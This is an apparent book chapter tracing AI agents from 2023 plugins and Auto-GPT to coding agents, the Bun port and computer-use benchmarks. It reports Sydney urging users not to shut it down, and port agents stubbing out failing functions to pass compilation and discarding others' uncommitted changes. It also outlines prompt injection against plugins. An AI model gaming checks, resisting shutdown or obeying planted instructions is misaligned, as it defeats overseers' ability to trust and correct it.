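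Each plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service, and the first ones came from twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. To make a plugin, a developer wrote a short description of the service for the model to read and a precise list of the requests the service accepted. OpenAI's example was a to-do list program. If a user switched on the plugin, ChatGPT received its description as part of the conversation. When the user then asked ChatGPT to add an item to the list, the model could output a tool call, which OpenAI's software passed to the program.

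OpenAI also supplied two plugins of its own. One was a web browser that could retrieve pages but not submit forms, so it couldn't buy anything. The other ran code the model wrote, in a closed environment with no internet access. Both were close to the data-gathering that Karnofsky had said a tool could do.

The outside services could do more. Before the launch, OpenAI had asked testers to misuse plugins, and they found ways to send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information that users had given to a plugin. They also succeeded with prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI responded by restricting what plugins could do and admitting users gradually. So the first agent features from a large laboratory were limited, and users still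 directed the conversation one message at a time.

### The loop inside Auto-GPT

A week later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, published a program without most of these limits. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's own description, presents it as an experiment that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to reach whatever goal the user sets. (LLM stands for large language model.) It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and worked like this:

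1. The user gives the agent a role and a few goals in plain English, such as finding the best headphones under a certain price and saving a report.
2. The wrapper combines the goals with a list of available commands, recent results and any relevant notes from earlier steps, and sends everything to GPT-4.
3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command to carry out next, for instance a web search.
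4. The wrapper shows the command to the user and waits for permission, unless the user has switched on a mode that skips this step.
5. The wrapper runs the command, adds the result to the record and returns to step 2. It stops when GPT-4 issues a command to finish.

The software company noze, in *AutoGPT*, sums up the cycle as plan, think, criticize and act. The first three steps are requests for more text. They made the agent's behavior easier to follow and may have caught some mistakes, but the same model wrote both the plan and the criticism, so it could miss the same flaw twice.

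BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, focused more on planning. It kept a list of tasks, had the model complete the first one, and then had it add new tasks and reorder the list based on the result. In the first version the model could only write text, so BabyAGI chose its own next steps but couldn't act on anything outside its task list. A loop and the ability to act are therefore separate additions to a chatbot, although most people who wanted one also wanted the other.

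Auto-GPT drew attention very quickly. According to Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, it was the top trending project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by 3 April, and had more than 33,000 stars by 12 April, or about 2,500 a day. People use stars to bookmark projects, so the count doesn't measure how many ran the program or used it for work. By late November 2026 the total was 188,200, but Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* recorded only 826 new stars over 61 days, or about 14 a day. The developers were still active, merging 1,412 sets of changes over the same period, and the project now offers tools for building agents.

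### Why the first agents failed

Matt Rickard wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (June 2023) that most agent and plugin frameworks didn't work. They might manage one call to an outside service, but they soon broke or misbehaved. This was partly because the models were limited and partly because the chance of failure grows with each step of a long job.

The standard version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens (fragments of text), or roughly ten pages, at once. That had to include the goals, the list of commands, the latest results and the model's reply. As a job went on, older material no longer fitted. Auto-GPT stored it in a database and fetched the notes that seemed most similar to the current step, but these didn't always include the one that mattered. If the agent had rejected a pair of headphones because they were out of stock, and that note wasn't fetched, the model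 might choose the same pair again.

Agents that lost their notes also got stuck in loops. A model that receives nearly the same text will probably produce nearly the same output, so an agent was likely to repeat a failed command unless the wrapper gave it a clear record of the failure. It could repeat a search indefinitely, and the user paid for each repetition. Developers were already paying to send the same conversation history to OpenAI with every call.

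Even without these problems, small errors added up. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

```
chance of success = p^n
0.95^20 = 0.36
```

An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore finishes a 20-step job in only about 36% of attempts.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
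|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A model that was impressive in chat could therefore be nearly useless as an agent. A person who gets one bad answer in twenty can usually spot it and ask again, but an unattended agent with the same error rate would make about one mistake per 20-step job on average. To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Improving accuracy from 95% to 99% would look minor in conversation but would more than double the share of 20-step jobs that succeed.

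The formula can underestimate an agent's reliability because real agents can correct some of their errors, as the one in the repair example did. If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but catches and fixes half of them, its effective reliability is 97.5% per step, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises to about 60%. The formula can also overestimate reliability, because an unnoticed error becomes part of the text on which the model bases later decisions, which may make each further step more likely to go wrong. This is less of a problem for programs with good tests, since running them exposes many of the errors. A search for the best headphones has no such test, so an agent that misread a price at step 3 may still write a confident report at step 20.

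### Function calling

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had fine-tuned, or trained further on selected examples, to recognize when a request needed an outside program and to output the call in the right format (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). A developer describes the available functions in advance. If the user then asks to email Anya about coffee next Friday, the model outputs a call to `send_email` with the recipient and message filled in.

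Earlier wrappers relied on written instructions alone to get a model to produce output that software could read. If the model added an extra sentence or left out a bracket, the step could fail even when the decision was right. Fine-tuning made such failures less likely. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that the developer's code still runs the function and passes the result back to the model. He saw this as an implementation of ReAct, a 2022 research method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

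So OpenAI left the loop to outside developers and retrained the models, which only it could do. This is some evidence that the wrapping claim is only half right, although the retraining was modest. It taught the models how to request an action but did little to improve their choice of actions over long sequences. Training models on the outcomes of whole sequences of actions came later. OpenAI also advised developers to have the user confirm any action with effects in the real world, such as sending an email or making a purchase, partly because somebody had shown that text returned by an outside program could trick the model into unintended actions.

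### Customers, ambition and investors

OpenAI said in its plugin announcement that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. It also cited its own working paper, which found that language models with access to tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. Companies usually say that customers want their new products, but Auto-GPT is independent evidence of some kind of demand, because thousands of people took an interest in a program that its own developers warned might often be broken.

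Accounts of how people used plugins were less favorable. Raza Habib's *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* describes a meeting that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held with Habib and 20 other developers. OpenAI later had the post's contents removed, but according to a saved copy, Altman thought plugins other than browsing lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them for the product to succeed. He suggested that many people who thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Willison similarly reported that he used the browser and the code plugin every day in his own work, but hadn't kept using any of the plugins from other companies.

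The two plugins that caught on read and calculated without buying or booking anything. This is weak evidence that users in 2023 wanted better tools and had little interest in agents, because many of the outside plugins also did little more than look things up. Rickard's simpler explanation for their failure was that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. The model's unreliability would also have put people off. Branwen had expected agents to displace tools unless the agents were considerably worse, which they were in 2023.

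OpenAI, though, was interested in agents before there was a market for them. In 2016 it released Gym, a collection of practice environments for programs that learn by acting, and Universe, which let such programs operate games and websites by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence, the company's stated goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chatbot that only gives advice doesn't meet this definition, however good the advice, because it isn't autonomous.

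Research ambition therefore explains why OpenAI would build agents without customers asking for them, but it explains the events of spring 2023 less well. OpenAI's first mass product was a chatbot, and Richards, who took the same model further than OpenAI's plugins did, ran a company that aimed to apply video game techniques in other fields. Ambition is also hard to separate from demand in the Charter, because its definition of success is based on work that somebody would pay for.

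Investors were also an audience for these products. OpenAI announced plugins on the morning of a San Francisco conference hosted by the venture capital firm Sequoia, where Altman was speaking. According to Every's *OpenAI*, a newsletter essay by someone who was there, the investors and chief executives in the room "instantly understood the significance". When Fortune (2023) covered Auto-GPT and BabyAGI three weeks later, the investor Nathan Benaich told the magazine that autonomous agents were at an early stage but offered "an exciting opportunity". Before ChatGPT existed, investors had backed Adept, a startup devoted to turning language models into agents.

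Investors' excitement shows that agents helped laboratories raise money, but not that laboratories would have ignored agents without it. Investors care about agents because they expect customers to pay for them eventually, so investment partly reflects expected demand, though it can far exceed current demand. The conference was in late March, and by early June Altman was telling developers that most plugins had failed to catch on. A laboratory that depended only on its customers might have stopped working on agents at that point.

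OpenAI withdrew plugins in 2024 but kept trying to turn ChatGPT into an agent. According to *OpenAI's Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system* (2025), neither plugins nor the GPT Store that followed them really caught on. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce, a much larger ambition than letting a chatbot look up flights. Later that year, in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), he described a personal AI that would remember the user's whole life and work across every service. In October, Alex Heath reported in *ChatGPT eats the world* (2025) that other companies' apps were returning to ChatGPT, and he thought OpenAI wanted to become the way people reach the rest of the internet.

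Other laboratories used similar language. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promoted Grok 3 as the start of an age of reasoning agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists business sense, user demand and investor excitement as the reasons for building agents. Yudkowsky isn't a neutral observer, because he has argued since 2012 that tools wouldn't remain the norm, but the laboratories' own statements support all three reasons.

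Research ambition best explains the work laboratories did before anyone would buy it, and competition for investment probably helps explain why they continued after releasing a product that few people used. By April 2023 people were clearly interested in the idea of an agent, but demand for the agents available was weak. This matters for the usefulness claim, because ambitious laboratories with eager investors might have built agents even if most customers preferred advice.

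### Keeping score in 2023

On 8 April 2023, nine days after Richards published Auto-GPT, Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right about tools and agents, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* In the replies, JP Addison, a programmer who worked on the forum's software, said he thought both sides had been fairly wrong. In his view, AI had become far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but the systems were also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him, because he would have expected a system to need agency to become so capable.

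Oliver Habryka, who runs the related site LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that the models had learned to predict people, who are fairly agentic, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison answered that the systems were agentic compared with a rock, but far less so than he would have expected from an AI that can pass the law school admission test. He added that testers at ARC Evals, which examined GPT-4 before its release, seemed to have had to coax it into fairly basic agency. Both could be right, because Habryka's example was about whether a chatbot appears to have its own goals and Addison's was about how well it carries out a task.

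Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, sided with the institute. He wrote that the world was heading toward agents by default and that "coordination is needed to not build agents". He said he would be proven very wrong if, five years later in April 2028, the most advanced systems were "basically autocomplete", unable to carry out long series of actions without people and unable to learn while in use, and this had happened without any coordinated effort to slow the development of agents. All of these conditions had to hold together, so the coding agents that now work through long jobs by themselves have already ruled out that result, whether or not they can learn while in use.

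Another commenter, RobertM, thought the distinction between tools and agents made little difference to safety. Even if a laboratory didn't connect its model to the world, he said, people on the internet had shown that they would quickly do it themselves. The experiments of 2020 to 2023 support his view. They also partly support the wrapping claim, since the loop that let a model act was as trivial as Tallinn had supposed. Getting an agent to finish a long job reliably took more than a loop, and much of the rest had to come from the companies that trained the models.

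## Programming assistants that became coding agents

The agents of 2023 were too unreliable to show whether buyers prefer agents to tools that only give advice. Programming is a fairer test of the usefulness claim. Coding agents became good enough that companies now pay billions of dollars a year for them, while products that only make suggestions remained available.

### From finishing a line to finishing a job

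Microsoft's GitHub opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. Copilot worked inside the code editor. As a developer typed, it proposed the next few words or lines, and the developer accepted them or kept typing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of these products, calls it the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a language model. It was a tool in Karnofsky's sense. To fix the leap-year bug from earlier, the developer had to see the failing test, find the faulty function and start typing a correction, which Copilot might complete.

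After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers also asked chatbots to explain unfamiliar code, look for bugs and write short pieces of code. They pasted error messages into the chat and pasted the answers back into their editors. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a rival editor, offered chat inside the editor, where the model could read the project's files directly.

Coding agents, which could act on their answers, followed in early 2025. The developer described a task, and the agent moved through the project, edited several files, ran the tests and corrected its mistakes. This is the wrapper loop described earlier. Some of these agents ran inside editors, while Anthropic's Claude Code ran in a command line. The developer watched, approved changes and decided what to keep.

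In May 2025 OpenAI's Codex and a new version of Copilot went further. A developer can assign Copilot an "issue", a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, as they would assign it to a colleague. The agent starts a computer in GitHub's cloud, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and returns a pull request, a set of changes for somebody to review before they are added to the project. Demirer and colleagues call such agents "async" and those that work alongside the developer "sync", but note that Claude Code and Codex can do either.

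By 2026 one developer could supervise dozens of agents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes running about 64 copies of Claude at a time, many of them only to check the others' work. In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), Carl Franzen reports that Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments lasting weeks. The table shows the leap-year repair at each of the first four stages.

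| Part of the job | Autocomplete | Chat | Agent beside the developer | Agent that returns a pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the repair | person | person | person | person |
| Find the faulty code | person | person, later with the software's help | software | software |
| Write the correction | person, with suggestions | software | software | software |
| Put it in the file | person | person | software, often after approval | software |
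| Run the tests and respond | person | person | software | software |
| Accept the finished change | person | person | person | person |

### Why programming came first

Small errors add up over a long job unless the agent can notice them, and programming has unusually good ways to find them. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules and identifies the offending line. Tests catch many of the remaining errors. Both give results within seconds or minutes, as text the model can use in its next attempt.

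Programmers had also made most mistakes easy to undo long before there were agents. They record their work as commits, which are described changes they can reverse, and they usually work on a separate copy of the project, called a branch. A bad edit on a branch affects no users until somebody merges it. Karnofsky's choice between report() and execute() therefore matters less here than he supposed, since an agent can execute freely on the copy and report the result. But an agent that can run any command can also erase a branch or reach systems outside it.

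The work was already digital, too. Code, error messages and file names are text, so developers could connect a language model to them without building a robot or teaching the model to read a screen. Demirer and colleagues add that code has a regular structure and that there was a lot of it to train on.

The people building coding agents were also their first users. A programmer at an AI company could see an agent fail, change the wrapper that afternoon and try again, without needing a customer to explain whether the result was good. Programmers can also test code and undo changes to it. These conditions make coding a favorable case for agents, so their success at it is weaker evidence about work without tests or an undo command.

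### What customers paid

Anthropic put Claude Code on general sale in May 2025. In a February 2026 announcement quoted by Simon Willison (2026), the company said the product's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled in six weeks. Run-rate revenue is an annual projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the figure implies a little over $200 million a month. Weekly users had doubled over the same six weeks. Business subscriptions had quadrupled, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*.

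Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's total run rate that month at $14 billion, so Claude Code supplied about 18% of it. That share excludes what other companies pay Anthropic, per use, to run their coding products on Claude. According to company announcements tracked by Willison, the total passed $47 billion in May. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on training models for coding with attracting its business customers.

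Autocomplete made money as well. GitHub charged individuals $10 a month for Copilot in 2022. In July 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. The subscription included chat by then and has included agents since 2025, so later Copilot revenue can't be divided between its advisory features and its agents.

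Revenue from autocomplete and revenue from agents would be hard to compare even with better figures. Autocomplete sends the model a short piece of text and gets a few lines back, usually for a flat monthly fee. An agent sends the model the growing record of its work at every step, and many customers pay by the amount of text, so agents can earn far more from the same number of people. But customers could have stayed with the cheaper product, so their willingness to pay larger bills is evidence that agents are more useful, and better evidence than GitHub stars were in 2023.

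It is less clear how long the growth will last. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Growth fell from about 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and the article raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Growth of 45% in a quarter would be exceptional in almost any other business, so the slowdown is at most an early sign of saturation.

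### Who writes the code

The AI companies also publish the share of their own code that AI writes. In the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to the prospectus, engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work and write less of the code line by line.

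Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't say whether a contribution means a line or a whole set of changes, or how much of Claude's code is used without human corrections. Anthropic also admits that no outsider has verified several of its operating figures. The figures also advertise Claude Code, because they present it as doing nearly all the engineering at the company that sells it.

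The two numbers are also hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing. If output per engineer rose 45-fold and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers who now spend their time directing and reviewing probably don't write that much by hand. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, or Anthropic counts contributions and volume differently.

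Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 he put the share well above 30%. He was counting suggestions that engineers had accepted, so much of this code could have come from autocomplete rather than agents.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from an amended version of the filing, that the value of Claude usage inside Anthropic has exceeded the company's staff costs, excluding pay in shares, every month since April 2026. Anthropic values that usage at the prices it charges customers, which presumably exceed its own costs. A customer that pays those prices and doesn't sell Claude might use it less.

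### Porting Bun to Rust

Sumner's account of one very large job shows what agents can do more clearly than a percentage does. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes several other tools for developers. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

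Bun had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, written in a language called Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when a program has finished using it. Forgetting to do so makes the program use more and more memory, and releasing the same memory twice can crash it. Bun had many such bugs. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects much of the code that causes them, but Sumner thought a rewrite in Rust would take a small team a year and stop nearly all other work. He planned to spend a week finding out whether Claude could do it.

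Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents went through the whole codebase to work out when the program should release each piece of memory. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows ran over the next 11 days. Typically, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner instructed them to assume it was wrong. At the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. Agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and moved on to the tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

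Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, several agents were interfering with one another's work by using commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any change that needed a paragraph of justification.

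He merged the result on 14 May 2026, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The tests on one version of Linux numbered 60,624 and contained about 1.4 million checks. He confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted any. The change added more than a million lines, so he couldn't read all of it, but he read much of the new code beside the original. For the rest he relied on the tests and on checking that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

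The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, according to figures on Bun's website. The agents read more than 100 tokens for every one they wrote, mostly text they had already processed in an earlier step, which is why agents cost so much to run. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but says the team would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

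The port from Zig to Rust is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has fixed. One bug came from a line that updated a list inside a check. The Zig program always ran the code inside the check, but the Rust version left it out of the copy that users received. The line looked almost identical in both languages, and it worked in the developers' test builds. But the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs and is 2% to 5% faster. Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy.

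Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, was less impressed with the project's history. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that when Sumner joined the Zig community, he took on problems before he was equipped to solve them, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". If some of Bun's bugs came from working that fast, more careful work in Zig might have reduced them too. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either, and calls his team's mix of automatic and manual memory management unusual.

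The port suited agents unusually well because the old program already specified what the new one had to do, and its tests, written in a third language, worked on both versions. Few software projects begin with a complete, testable description of the finished product. But the port is a clear example of a buyer wanting an outcome rather than advice. Advice on converting half a million lines would have been almost useless to a team without a year to spare for the work, and if the team had used a chatbot, somebody would have had to paste the files in and out.

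### More code than software

Developers had told Demirer that they could do in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan, where he teaches. He and his colleagues studied how much the speedup affected the amount of software developers finished. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use and followed more than 100,000 developers who began using AI coding products in 2022 or 2025.

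People tend to try a new product when they are already busy, so new users' output might have risen anyway, and many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. The study therefore matched each new user with a developer who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active in the weeks before. It then measured each person's output against their own previous average. The main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30, after the initial burst of experimentation.

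| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

The last column shows only work the agents submitted themselves, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. A release is a version the developers package for others to use. Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

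The study explains the shrinking numbers by the work people still do between stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what belongs in a release. In its model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and a number σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of checking and assembling it. If the human effort at a stage stays the same while the supply of code becomes unlimited, that stage's output can grow only by a fixed factor (for σ below 1):

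```
largest possible factor = (1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))
```

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on its supply. If 1% more code would raise the stage's output by 0.5%, θ is 0.5, and with σ at 0.25 the largest possible factor is about 1.26, so even unlimited free code would raise output by only about 26%. If θ were 0.9, the factor would be about 2.15. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(1 − θ), the ceiling that Amdahl's law gives in Branwen's trading example. The GitHub data measure the kind of loss that he expected would push firms to remove the person, but in this study people still reviewed the agents' pull requests before merging them.

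The percentages are averages across developers and probably overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. In the real data, agents working beside the developer likewise raised commits more among the least active quarter of users (217%) than among the most active (62%).

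The additional software also didn't attract many additional users. The study counted new programs in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a download site. Overall, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

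These results are observational, so the matching may not have removed every difference between users and non-users. The same method applied to Docker, a popular programming product without AI, showed a lasting 23% rise in commits, which suggests how large the remaining bias might be. That is small compared with the 109% for agents but similar to the effects on releases. The study also cites a 2025 randomized trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

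Other limits may have led the study to understate the effect of agents. The data don't cover programs that companies write for internal use, which may be where many agents work. They include only people who first used agents in 2025, and end no later than March 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the increase in commits became much larger after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Agents as capable as those that ported Bun may therefore have had a larger effect on releases than the study could record.

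Buyers who want outcomes presumably care more about releases than lines of code, so the results weaken one reading of the sales figures. Companies were paying for large increases in activity and getting much smaller increases in published software. Some may accept this, because an agent that saves an hour of tedious work is worth money even if the product ships on the same day. Others may expect releases to catch up, and might cut their spending if that doesn't happen.

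### Whether buyers gave up the tools

Programmers mostly added agents to the tools they already used. Demirer and colleagues treat the effects of the three generations of products as cumulative because developers adopt the newer ones while still using the older ones. After developers adopted autonomous agents, they used agents that work alongside them about five times as much as before, and only a small share relied exclusively on autonomous agents. Copilot's subscription included all the forms, so customers didn't have to give up one to get another.

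There is a practical reason to keep both code suggestions and agents. A programmer who already knows what the next line should be can accept a suggestion faster than they can describe the task to an agent and check its work. Handing over the job makes more sense when it involves many files or a long search for a bug. Suggestions may therefore be the better product in the first case, although Branwen argues that advice is an inferior substitute for action.

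Outside the software industry, agents had spread much less by early 2026. For *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists that February and March. Many of them write code to analyze data, and 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The gap in regular use is probably smaller, since trying a tool is easier than adopting it. Still, these researchers had suitable work and access to the same products as software developers, and most continued to use AI only for advice.

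The usefulness claim therefore holds for programming in the sense that, once software that acts had become reliable, customers chose to pay heavily for it. They also kept using software that advises, and through 2025 they used agents they could watch more than agents they left to work alone.

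## Assistants that operate computers and do office work

Programmers could hand long jobs to agents partly because compilers and tests caught many mistakes and most of the rest could be undone. Mistakes in office work are harder to catch automatically and harder to undo. An expense claim has no test suite, for example, and a payment to the wrong supplier is hard to reverse. Many office programs can also be operated only through the screen. Office work is therefore a harder test of the usefulness claim than programming. It also bears more directly on Drexler's forecast of many bounded services, because it includes so many different kinds of task.

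### How a model uses a mouse and keyboard

A model that can process images as well as text can operate a computer through much the same loop as a coding agent. The wrapper sends it a screenshot and carries out the click or keystroke the model outputs.

```
history = the task
repeat:
    image = take a screenshot
    action = model(history, image)
    if action is "done" or "failed": stop
    carry out the action (click, type, scroll, press keys)
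    history = history + image + action
```

Researchers who test such agents also stop the loop after a fixed number of steps, as in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

Suppose a model has to enter a $480 invoice in an accounting program. The first screenshot shows a "New invoice" button, and the model outputs a click at the button's coordinates. The next screenshot shows a form, so the model clicks on the list of suppliers, picks one, clicks on the amount box and types 480. If the click on the list lands a few pixels too low, it selects the wrong supplier, but the form still looks complete. If a pop-up window opens between the screenshot and the click, the click lands on the pop-up. The model can discover either mistake only by examining a later image, because neither produces an error message.

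Operating a computer by clicking is slower and clumsier than a direct connection between programs, but much more general. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that this appeals to companies because developers don't have to build a separate connection for every application the AI needs. An agent that can click works with any program that has an on-screen interface, including old ones whose makers have gone out of business, whereas a 2023-style plugin worked with one service whose owner had agreed to take part.

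### From Claude's computer use to ChatGPT Work

In October 2024, Anthropic released a public test version of a feature that let developers have its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model operate a computer through screenshots. The company called the feature experimental and error-prone. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser running on OpenAI's own computers. It was at first available only to users in the United States who paid $200 a month. Operator asked users to enter passwords and payment details themselves and to confirm before it placed an order.

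In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research assistant, which read many web pages and wrote reports, and released the result inside ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. Google also started with separate tools. It showed an experimental browser agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024 and released a Gemini 2.5 model for computer use in October 2025. In 2026 it built the ability into a general model that can also search the web and call other programs, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Google lets companies that use the model require a person to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, but does not make this mandatory.

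By 2026 the companies were selling general work agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a study by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the free program OpenClaw as examples. All three browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop applications for the user. Codex began as a coding agent, so the products described in the previous section were merging with office assistants. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Work, where it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 for jobs such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo.

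These agents often do office work without clicking through the screen. XLANG Lab's researchers classified what several models did on office tasks and found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections between programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and about 37% on the screen. An agent that has to correct 400 rows of a spreadsheet can write a short program to do it, so programming skill helps with office work too. GPT-5.5's approach worked less well when a requirement was visible only on the screen.

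### How much of the work they can finish

OSWorld, published in 2024, was the standard test for two years. It has more than 360 tasks on real operating systems, and a script checks the result of each. According to a 2026 press release by the Chinese automation company Intelligence Indeed, the best models scored about 12% in 2024 and 72.6% by the end of 2025, just above the human average of 72.36%. The release also reports a score of 90.2% for the company's own agent in July 2026. That figure is advertising, but the best models from the large laboratories were already above 80%.

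A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because scores on such tasks revealed little about whole jobs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the agents often needed hundreds of actions. The researchers set up 31 imitation web services, including email, a bank and a team chat, and filled them with consistent records for an imaginary user.

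One task is to submit a claim for travel expenses. The agent has to read the company's instructions, find receipts in the user's email and match them with charges at the bank. The instructions don't give the user's employee details, so the agent has to find them in an earlier claim. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a second AI model with a limited set of answers.

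The researchers scored the final state of the computer in two ways. Partial credit counts the checkpoints the agent met, out of an average of about 27 per task. Full completion requires the whole job to be right. The table shows some results from June 2026, when each agent had up to 500 steps. The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
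|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $50 |

A person paid $50 an hour would cost about $80 for the median task. The best agent got about a fifth of the tasks right and cost more than four times as much for each of those, not counting the time someone would need to find out which ones they were. MiniMax M3 finished only five of the 108 tasks, probably among the easiest, so its low cost may be misleading. Branwen claimed that buyers prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, and on tasks of this length agents still were considerably worse.

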